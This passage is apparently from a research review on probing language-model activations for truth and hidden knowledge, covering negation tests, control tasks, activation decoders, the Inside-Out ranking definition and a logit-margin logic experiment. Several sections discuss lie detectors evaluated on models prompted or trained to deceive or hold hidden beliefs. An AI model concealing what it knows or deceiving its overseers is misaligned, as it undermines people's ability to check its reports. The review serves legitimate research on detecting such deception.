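Anyone who believes that the Earth orbits the Sun should reject the statement that it doesn't. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied this test to Azaria and Mitchell's method by training new probes on LLaMA-30b and evaluating them on negated versions of the original statements. The ranges below cover three layers.

| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
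|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, almost no negations | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated company statements | Other topics, almost no negations | 43–56% |
| Negated company statements | All topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

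A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each statement and its negation the same verdict, so it would be right about 18% of the time on negated scientific facts. The probes' actual accuracy was 37–41%, so negation affected their verdicts, but not reliably. The third row is stronger evidence against the method, because those probes did little better than guessing even though they had trained on the original scientific facts with their labels and on 550 negated statements about companies.

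To explain this, Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may strongly represent close associations, such as the one between "Beijing" and "China." In affirmative statements, close association goes with truth, so a probe trained only on these can rely on either. Close association goes with falsehood in negated statements, so training on both kinds removes the advantage of tracking association. In their experiments, it also improved accuracy on new negated statements. Model size matters too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than," but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

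*Truth is Universal* starts from the negation failure and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, so probes do not always fail on negation. But Levinstein and Herrmann's result means that a probe can be highly accurate even on a new topic by detecting a feature other than truth. Researchers can balance their training data against such a feature only if they have thought of it.

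### Statements that models write themselves

Swapping values between rows produces errors that a model would rarely make. The false statements a model writes are usually plausible, and a user would want a probe to catch those.

Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual statements, which three people then checked. The probe's accuracy fell to 56–64%, depending on the layer, partly because its cut-off led it to call about 70% of the statements true. Choosing a new cut-off on 30% of the statements raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4 scored 84% when asked to check the statements, so a stronger model could detect from the text many of the errors that the probe missed.

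Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, made the test more realistic. They chose plausible false values from tables and built true and false statements from models' own answers to questions. The earlier findings only partly held up in the two open models they studied, and probes still struggled to generalise to the model-generated statements.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) studies the errors that models make in their answers. According to Choo and colleagues' summary, a model's activations contain signals of an error even while the model is giving the wrong answer. These signals don't necessarily mean that the activations also contain the right answer. A student can be aware of guessing in an exam without knowing the answer, and a model's activations might similarly differ between recalling something and making it up.

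*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect recall, not truthfulness. If so, a probe could catch an invented birthday but would miss a popular misconception, because the model recalls it as readily as a fact. Error probes would then be useful for flagging answers to check, but not for finding better ones.

### One truth direction or several?

Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements about numbers also worked on statements about Spanish words, which suggests that larger models have one direction for truth across many topics. Researchers have since tried probes in cases where a model says something false for various reasons.

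In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt, which suggests that some probes had been detecting the prompt. If every false answer in a test comes from a conspiracy theorist and every true one from an ordinary assistant, a probe can score well just by detecting conspiracy theorists.

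*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the model to lie, but both probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for using separate probes to detect particular kinds of deception.

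Some of these failures may reflect how models represent lying more than how they represent truth. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and people lie in many ways, so a model could have a single truth direction but no single direction for deception. The evidence supports a shared truth direction for simple factual statements in larger models, but a probe that works on such statements may fail when the model is playing a role or has learned to deceive.

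### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a probe says "no" and the model answers "yes", it is tempting to conclude that the model knows the truth and is hiding it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They took each model's answer from its output probabilities and compared it with that of a logistic-regression probe on the final layer. They also tried a weighted average of the two. For GPT-J, the accuracies were:

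| Question set | Output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes–no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ: science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK: true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. In most disagreements at least one of them was uncertain, and the probe did better largely because its probabilities were better calibrated. Liu and colleagues use "deception" only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, without implying any intent. Only CREAK had many such cases, and the probe also made many errors there.

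On SciQ, averaging the output with the probe raised accuracy almost two points above the probe alone. This is also evidence that the output isn't simply a degraded version of what the probe finds, because averaging in a degraded version could hardly improve on the probe.

The prompt may explain most of the large gap on CREAK. An accuracy of 50.4% is no better than guessing, and the researchers used only one prompt for each dataset. They say a better one probably exists, especially for CREAK.

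The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples and the model had received none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the model, so we can't infer from this what the original model knew, but the result does suggest that much of the probe's advantage came from its training.

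Recent work has a similar imbalance. Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs further processing, and whether it changes something in the world. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 new requests. The models did much worse when asked to classify the requests in words, with four worked examples in the prompt.

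The labels, however, follow conventions that are hard to guess. "Find a hotel" is labeled as changing nothing, even if the user means to book one, because only the literal verb matters. A probe can learn this rule from 1,600 examples more easily than a model can from four. On 220 deliberately misleading requests, the probes beat the best classifier trained on the text alone by 20–24 points, so the activations do contain more than the wording. But part of the gap between the probes and the models' own classifications may reflect how well each had learned the labeling rules.

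### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

A powerful enough probe could answer questions by itself. If the activations only identified the statement, a probe with a built-in encyclopedia could look up whether it was true, and its accuracy would not be evidence of what the model knows. Real truth probes are far smaller, but they learn from labels and might memorise some of the information in them.

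A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones, but keeps them consistent for each entity. A coin flip might put Lagos in group A and Lima in group B, for every statement about those cities. The model cannot have learned the results of these coin flips. If a probe trains on some statements about Lagos and Lima and then correctly sorts other statements about them, it must have memorised which city belongs to which group. Subtracting this score gives the probe's selectivity:

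selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose one probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, while another scores 80% and 52%. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and the second has 28, so the second is better evidence about the model even though it is less accurate.

Azaria and Mitchell ran a rougher version of this check. Their probe reached 86.4% accuracy on its own training data with real labels but only 62.5% with shuffled labels, so it could not simply memorise thousands of statements. This check does not show whether the pattern the probe found was truth or something correlated with truth, such as association.

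A second safeguard is to hold out entities, which means putting all statements about a given city or company in either the training data or the test data, not both. Testing on a new topic usually does this, but not always. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored 97% on statements about capitals, compared with 69–88% on the other topics. They attribute some of this accuracy to the heavy overlap between the capitals and a set of statements about cities in the training data.

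Neither safeguard detects a probe that infers the answer from other information in the activations. Suppose a model's activations record how rich each county is, and a probe learns from its training labels that poorer counties have more mortgage arrears. The probe could then estimate arrears in counties outside its training data, even if the model had never connected wealth with arrears. It would also have high selectivity, because random labels have no such pattern to learn. Using only linear probes limits what a probe can compute, but a linear probe can still make this estimate by adding up relevant features.

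### Economic facts in hidden states

A Bank of England study tests this doubt well because it varies the labels. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the last token's activation at layer 25 of 32, fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights), and compared the regression's estimates with the numbers the model wrote. The data covered 3,142 US counties, regions in Britain, Germany and the EU, and 1,986 American firms. For the counties, they held out whole states so that a probe could not do well just by learning what a state's counties have in common.

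They scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the counties in the right order and 0 when the order is unrelated. For common statistics such as population, the model's written answers were at least as good as the regression's estimates, and many were exactly right. For obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the regression was much better, and the model's written answers bunched around a few values. Across the two American datasets, the regression's rank correlation was on average 0.16 higher for both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

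With only 25 labels, the regression beat the written answers on most statistics, by 5 points on average. Twenty-five labels cannot contain the answers for thousands of other counties, so most of the information must come from the activations. But they may be enough for the regression to learn which features of a county correlate with mortgage arrears.

Buckmann and colleagues tested whether a probe could estimate a target statistic without labels for it. They trained a small neural network on the true values of the other statistics and applied it to the activations for the target. Its estimates were usually less accurate than the model's written answers. Probes trained on the same statistic from other countries also did worse on average. There seems to be no general direction for "the number the prompt asks for" that a probe can learn on one statistic and read on another. The labels for mortgage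 arrears thus give the probe information specific to estimating arrears.

Next, they trained the network on the true values of the other statistics and the model's own written answers for the target. This version almost always beat the written answers, by 7.2 points on average. It can improve on its own labels because the written answers contain errors that vary from county to county, and a network trained to predict those answers from activations will tend to keep the regular part and lose some of the noise. The true values of the other statistics may also help. Because the training data included no true figures for the target, this result is the study's best evidence that the model holds more information about the target than it states.

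The model may still hold something other than an estimate of the statistic. For the American firms, the regression did equally well on most statistics when the prompt contained only the firm's name and the year, so it can't have relied on an estimate that the model computed in response to a question. More likely, it combined general information about the firm. For regions, naming the statistic improved the results, so the model's processing of the question contributed something there.

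Attempts to help the model use its information in written answers had limited success. Including five worked examples in the prompt did not improve its answers on average. A reasoning model, Qwen QwQ-32B, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for its non-reasoning base model. It did substantially better on the three county statistics where the base model was weakest, but not consistently on the others. A regression on the base model's activations still beat both on most statistics.

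According to the paper's subtitle, language models "know more than they say". Buckmann and colleagues describe this knowledge as a general understanding of counties and firms, and do not assume that the model has ever encountered the specific figure being estimated. A census table contains information about mortgage arrears in the same sense, since a statistician could estimate arrears from income and rents. The activations add information to such a table, and including them as extra data reduced the error in filling in missing county statistics by 14% on average. A probe can therefore show that a model has the information needed for a good estimate, but it is much harder to establish whether the model has made that estimate.

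### Decoders that answer in words

The doubt is greater when the probe is a language model. A linear probe outputs one number for a property the researcher chose in advance, whereas an activation-to-text decoder takes an activation and any question about it and outputs a text answer.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) train such a decoder. They give a target model an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, followed by an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. Another language model writes questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as how the assistant will speak ("Like a pirate"). The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers insert activations from the target's layer 15 into the decoder's first layer and train it to answer the questions, using 16,732 examples. They often leave out the instruction's activations so that the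 decoder cannot just copy the word "pirate". The activations of the later question still contain traces of the instruction, carried there by attention.

In one test, the target model had secret instructions to pretend to be a particular scientist. The decoder received only the model's activations from the user's messages, but its accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 points higher than that of GPT-4, which read the full conversation. The activations contained information from the instructions that the visible text did not make clear. The test therefore shows that a decoder can recover a hidden part of the input, but not that it can read the target model's knowledge of the world.

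In another test of such knowledge, the decoder received the activations for a phrase like "the World Cup winner Italy" and had to name the country's currency. It beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 points. However, a linear probe has no independent knowledge of currencies, while the decoder is a language model trained on text about Italy. If the activations only identify the country as Italy, the decoder can supply "euro" from its own training.

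*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations provide information beyond the input text. It compared LatentQA, a 2024 method that trains a decoder to answer questions about activations, with a baseline that received the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder and the baseline both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the decoder scored 61% and the baseline 68%. Patchscopes, an older method that inserts activations into a model without training it to read them, scored 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral.

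They then showed that a decoder could get the text it needs from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from a whole layer's activations. A language model given this reconstruction but no activations answered the questions as accurately as the decoder. Good scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that the decoder reads the target's knowledge, though the result doesn't prove that the decoder also works by reconstructing the input.

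A test can separate the two sources only if it uses facts that the target model knows and the decoder does not. For example, if only the target has learned which country a person named Alice comes from, the decoder can name it only by reading the activations. Li and colleagues built such a test under controlled conditions and found that the decoders' answers often came from their own knowledge instead of the target's.

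The problem is harder to notice when the decoder is a copy of the target, as it is in Pan and colleagues' work. Both models start with the same knowledge, so the target may well know what the decoder answers correctly, but a researcher could have learned as much by asking the target directly. The decoder can tell a researcher about latent knowledge only where its answer differs from the target's own, and the researcher then has to rule out that the decoder made the answer up.

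## Hidden knowledge: when activations rank answers better than the output does

Researchers can compare what any probe finds with what they could have learned from the model's output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to define hidden knowledge, which a model has if a score computed from its activations ranks possible answers better than every score computed from its output probabilities.

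### Knowledge as ranking

The definition starts from a fact with three parts, such as France, capital, Paris. For a question about that fact, the researcher lists the correct answers in all their wordings ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and plausible wrong answers of the same type (other cities). A scoring function S uses the model to give each answer a number. Knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that S puts in the right order:

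K(q; S) = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

The full K for a fact averages this over different phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if S orders every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

External scores may use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Internal scores may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

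average K(internal score) > highest average K among all external scores + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences.

K is an AUROC computed within a single question, so a probe can't get a high K just by detecting which questions are easy for the model. Across questions, such a probe will tend to score right answers higher than wrong ones, because easy questions get more right answers. But it will give all answers to the same question the same score, and its K will be 0 because ties count as failures.

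### The Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the measure by asking Gemma-2-9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers are correct, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
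|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which puts one more pair in the wrong order. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two. Only the probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

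The probe gives even its top-ranked answer a probability below 0.5, so as a true-or-false classifier with the usual cut-off it would reject all six answers. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the answers. A rule that looked for words shared with the question would also score 8/8, because the question and both correct answers contain "Volvo" and none of the wrong answers do. Evidence for hidden knowledge therefore has to come from the whole set of questions.

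### About 1,700 questions, a thousand answers each

The main study used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions for each model. The questions ask who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are specific and hard to guess. A question about someone's spouse has billions of possible answers, while a question about a capital city has only about 200.

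The candidate answers for each question were the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer from the database Wikidata, so it was added. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5-14B, graded the answers. Its accuracy was above 99% in a human check, but wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so marking every answer wrong would also have given high accuracy. Of the answers it marked correct, 91–100% were correct, depending on the relation, which is a more informative measure.

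The external scores were the three in the Volvo table, with a single prompt for P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with a wrong one, which they obtained by sampling with more randomness. Training on whatever answers the model gave might have taught the probe to recognise questions the model tends to answer correctly, which would not help it choose between answers to the same question.

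The probe had the highest K in all twelve combinations of model and relation. The table shows its lead as a percentage of the best external score, so a probe score of 0.57 against an external score of 0.50 would count as 14%.

| Model | Answers sampled per question | Relative gap in K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 57% |
| Average of these three | | 40% |
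| Qwen3-32B | 200 | 12.5% |

P(True) was always the best of the three external scores, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. The probe beat the other two scores by much more, so without P(True), Llama's gap would have looked far larger.

A control experiment indicates that the probe used something the model had computed, not just the wording of the answers. The wording was a concern because the correct training answers all matched Wikidata's exactly, while the wrong ones were random samples, so the probe could have learned what a Wikidata name looks like. Keeping the training and test sets from sharing entities in the same role did not rule this out. Gekhman and colleagues trained classifiers on the words of each question and answer, and on the average of the model's input embeddings. On a test with one right and one wrong answer per question, these classifiers scored 49–51%, the same as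 guessing, while the probe scored 64.0%, a modest score for a choice between two answers.

### Right answers that the models never produced

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those without a correct sample. In 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

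Some of these successes must be luck, because a random ranking of one right answer and n wrong ones puts the right one first once in n + 1 times. With only five wrong answers per question, luck alone would produce a rate of one in six. The paper's counts for the spouse questions suggest an average of more than 200 different answers per question, so luck probably explains little of the total. Luck matters more for questions like the Volvo one, where the model kept repeating a few names.

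The practical gains were smaller. The researchers used each score to pick one of the 1,000 sampled answers:

| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, after adding the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

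The 32.0% shows how much the models lose by never producing the right answer, but reaching it requires already having that answer. In practice, the probe beat the best output score in the comparison by 1.4 points, and the comparison left out P(True), the external score with the highest K.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least. Its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 23.7%, whereas Llama's rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. K depends on how a score ranks every wording of the right answer, but choosing a right answer requires only one of them to rank first. With two right answers and three wrong ones, the order right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right has a K of 3/6 and puts a right answer first. The order wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong has a higher K, 4/6, but puts a wrong answer first. A large gap in K can therefore accompany a small gain in accuracy.

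### From three scores to every score

The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. They describe their result as a lower bound on hidden knowledge because a better probe might reveal more. But a better external score might also reveal more, which would shrink the gap, so the measured gap could be too small or too large.

The comparison also favoured the probe, which had 2,000 labelled pairs to learn from and a choice of layers, while the external scores had no training. A fairer test would fit a small classifier to several external scores using the same labels. It could also average P(True) over different prompts, show the model all the candidates at once, or let it reason before judging.

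Taken literally, though, the requirement to beat "every external score" is too strict. In Llama-3-8B, the logits are more than 100,000 weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in the final activation, so someone with all the logits could normally solve for the activation. The full list of output probabilities is nearly as good, since it determines the logits up to one constant added to all of them. An external score could therefore reconstruct the final activation and run a probe on it. Gekhman and colleagues found that their probes did only slightly worse in the last layers than in the best ones, so this score would probably rank answers almost as well as their internal score, leaving almost no hidden knowledge by their definition.

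The result is better read as showing only that a simple probe ranks answers better than a few simple ways of reading the output do. That is still worth knowing, but its importance depends on which other ways of reading the output a researcher could reasonably have tried.

Most of a probe's advantage can disappear when the baseline uses more information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a classifier to detect wrong answers to cybersecurity questions. The classifier used the prompt, the answer's text and form, token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples, and stated confidence. They then measured how much adding activations raised AUROC. When the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, the gain was 0.0016 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0040 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice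 questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596, respectively. Llama's gain fell to 0.0387 when the baseline also included the model's full response.

The tiny gains on recall are weak evidence about hidden knowledge. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a catalogue number that did not exist, and the same numbers could appear in the training and test data. The classifier could therefore learn from its labels which numbers were real, and for Qwen the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. That left so little room for improvement that even very informative activations could not have added much. The multiple-choice result is more useful because it shows that activations contain some information about errors that a broad set of output signals misses, and that they can add much less to those signals than the probe's score alone would suggest. But Li and colleagues compared answers across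 questions, so their figures do not measure K.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small gain from using activations. They predicted whether an answer was correct 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline built from prompt features, but 2.5 points worse on obscure items. Both differences were within the variation between test runs. The paper points out that a model's late activations must contain information about whether it will refuse a question, since the model itself determines that, but the model need not represent whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world.

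### A large gap over a weak baseline

A poor external score can make the gap look enormous. An earlier version of *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used fifty questions with known answers to compute a difference-in-means direction, then scored new answers along it. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 61.1% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 44.4% to 66.5% for Gemma-2-2B. On *TruthfulQA*, which tests for common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 28.7% to 80.4%.

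The paper concludes that models represent correctness internally but fail to route it to their output. However, the researchers scored the output only by the length-normalised probability of each answer's text, which is often a bad measure. They did not show the model lettered options, use P(True) or correct for surface forms. In Hua and colleagues' tests of a Gemma-2 model on ARC-Challenge, changing the template alone made a far bigger difference than the 22 points that the direction added for Gemma-2-2B. The comparison therefore shows that the direction beats this way of reading the output, but not whether it would beat a good one.

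The *TruthfulQA* result has a second weakness. The test is designed so that ranking answers by probability does badly, because common misconceptions are probable text. The researchers derived the direction from fifty labelled *TruthfulQA* questions, which may be enough to learn how the test's true answers differ in style from its false ones. When they used the direction from ARC-Challenge instead, the gain in three small models was 5–13 points, compared with 38–45 points for the *TruthfulQA* direction. They take this as evidence that models have separate directions for different kinds of correctness, but a direction that captures patterns specific to one test would produce the same results. A classifier trained on the answers' text would help to distinguish these explanations.

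The direction did not help with answers the model wrote freely. On TriviaQA, using it to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to the different format of the answers. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

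### A model that answers YES 1,200 times

The output can also contain an answer that the model's reply doesn't show. In an experiment from September 2026, researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others contained a single change that made it invalid, such as a negation or two swapped roles. The model answered YES every time, so it was right 50% of the time.

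A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from its training data. By Gekhman and colleagues' standard, this would be hidden knowledge only if no output score did as well. To check, the researchers computed the logit margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. Its AUROC was 0.887, so the model's output probabilities already provided most of the probe's ability to separate valid from invalid conclusions.

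The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and here the margin was always above zero. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.6 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.2. The margins rank the two conclusions correctly, but the model answers YES to both. On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance the researchers call the threshold offset.

Moving the cut-off repairs much of the damage. The new rule is to answer YES only if

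logit(YES) − logit(NO) > τ

The researchers fitted the single number τ on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each structure in turn. With τ at about 2.93, the invalid conclusion in the example gets a NO, and the model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, only the information that half of the conclusions were valid. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which estimates the bias from a placeholder such as "N/A", reached only 55.9%, because the estimate varied widely with the placeholder.

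Worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as changing the cut-off. With four examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 81%. The AUROC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have recentred the margin without making the model much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. That improvement may come from new computation, so it does not show that the model had already reached the better verdict before it started reasoning.

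The offset also explains much of the effect of wording. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt with meaningful answer words, the size of the offset had a rank correlation of −0.93 with accuracy. Once the offset passed about two standard deviations, accuracy was no better than guessing, however well the margin ranked the conclusions. The pretrained-only version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model already answered YES nearly every time, so fine-tuning did not create the problem.

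Larger models had less to repair:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers scored lower than the middle-sized model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. A researcher who looked only at the text would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

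### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Comparing the written answer, the margin and the probe separates three situations that look identical from the model's replies.

| Situation | Margin | Probe | Example: Qwen3-0.6B | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks well, but the cut-off is wrong | Adds little | Most of the failure on logic (margin 0.887) | Move the cut-off |
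| Concealment | Ranks worse than the probe | Ranks well | The remaining gap on logic (0.887 against 0.964) | Read the activations |
| Absence | Near guessing | Near guessing | Long mazes (0.538 and 0.581) | None, if the information is missing |

"Concealment" here does not imply an intent to deceive. "Absence" is provisional, since it means only that neither the margin nor a linear probe detected anything, and another method might.

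The maze task served as a control. The probe succeeded on logic partly because edited conclusions often sound less plausible. With the premises removed, it still reached 0.817 overall and 0.933 on negated conclusions. For conclusions with swapped roles, which use the same words as the valid ones, it reached only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This difference is much better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

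The researchers wrote the maze statements so that their wording did not reveal the answer, and a probe given only the statement scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every statement. For paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. For paths of four to six steps, they scored 0.538 and 0.581, so the method does not always find hidden answers.

The short mazes complicate the researchers' conclusion that little is concealed. On those mazes, the probe beat the margin by 0.118, while the margin beat guessing by only 0.087. Someone using only the output probabilities would have missed more than half of the probe's gain over guessing. Concealment was small on the logic task, which the model nearly solved, and larger where the model solved the problem only in part.

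### When the text gives the answer away

The same researchers also tested the more common design, in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They found no advantage for the activations in this design. A baseline that used ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probe. Keyword matching determined which answers counted as correct for these scores. When two stronger language models graded the 4-billion-parameter model's answers instead, the baseline scored 0.947 under strict grading and the probe scored 0.818.

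The explanation is that these models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, and the text alone showed that such answers were incomplete. Keyword matching made the problem worse because it labelled answers partly by their surface features, so any representation of those features could predict the label. Stricter grading cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

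Gekhman and colleagues' study is less exposed to this objection. Its answers were short names, its grader compared meanings, and its text-based controls did no better than guessing. But the baseline matters for the many studies that report a probe's accuracy on a model's own writing without checking how much a reader could tell from the text alone.

### From logic to recall

A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the gap in factual recall, although the logic experiment might suggest that it accounts for most hidden knowledge. K depends only on the order of the scores, and a bias towards "correct" that raises every answer's margin equally does not change that order. In the Volvo example, P(True) was above 0.9 for two wrong answers. Correcting this calibration problem with a new cut-off would leave K at 5/8.

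The gap in recall should be compared with the part of the logic gap that does not depend on the cut-off. In logic, the probe's AUROC was about 9% higher than the margin's for the smallest model and about 1% higher for the other two. In recall, Gekhman and colleagues found relative gaps of 12.5–57% in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because an AUROC of 0.98 leaves almost no room for a better score. Still, they give no reason to expect the gap in recall to shrink to the size found in logic.

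The tasks also differ in where the model gets its information. A logic problem gives the premises in the prompt, and the model has to work out what follows. To recall who wrote a book, the model has to retrieve something stored during training, and it may only partly succeed. Ashuach and colleagues found private information about correctness on factual questions but not in mathematics. This fits the difference between the tasks, since the information appeared from the early to middle layers onward and grew with depth. Such model-specific information thus seems to matter more in recall, and a synthetic logic task is a poor guide to how much of it reaches the output.

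The logic experiment suggests a specific weakness in the recall study. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) by asking the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. In the logic experiment, replacing meaningful answer words with arbitrary letters could reverse the margin. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell to 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The model still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, but attached the letters to the wrong verdicts. A milder version of this effect could have lowered P(True) in the recall study, perhaps more for Gemma and Mistral than for Llama. Repeating the study with the words "Yes" and "No", both orders of the options and a few worked examples would show how much of the 40% depends on the prompt.

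Newer models also fail to output many facts they encode. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their questions to failures to recall such facts. Because the original passage prompts the model to generate the fact in its own text, the fact is latent knowledge, but it may not be hidden knowledge by the ranking definition. Testing whether these models also have knowledge that only a probe can reach would require access to their activations, which most outside researchers do not have.

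## Knowledge as consistency: contrast-consistent search and other methods without labels

A supervised probe needs labels, so it needs questions that people can already answer. Someone who wants to know whether a huge program contains a hidden security flaw may have only human guesses to train on. A probe trained on those guesses will learn what people think, much like the human simulator in ARC's report. Even training on correct labels assumes that the model agrees with people about what is true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes avoiding this assumption as the advantage of methods without labels.

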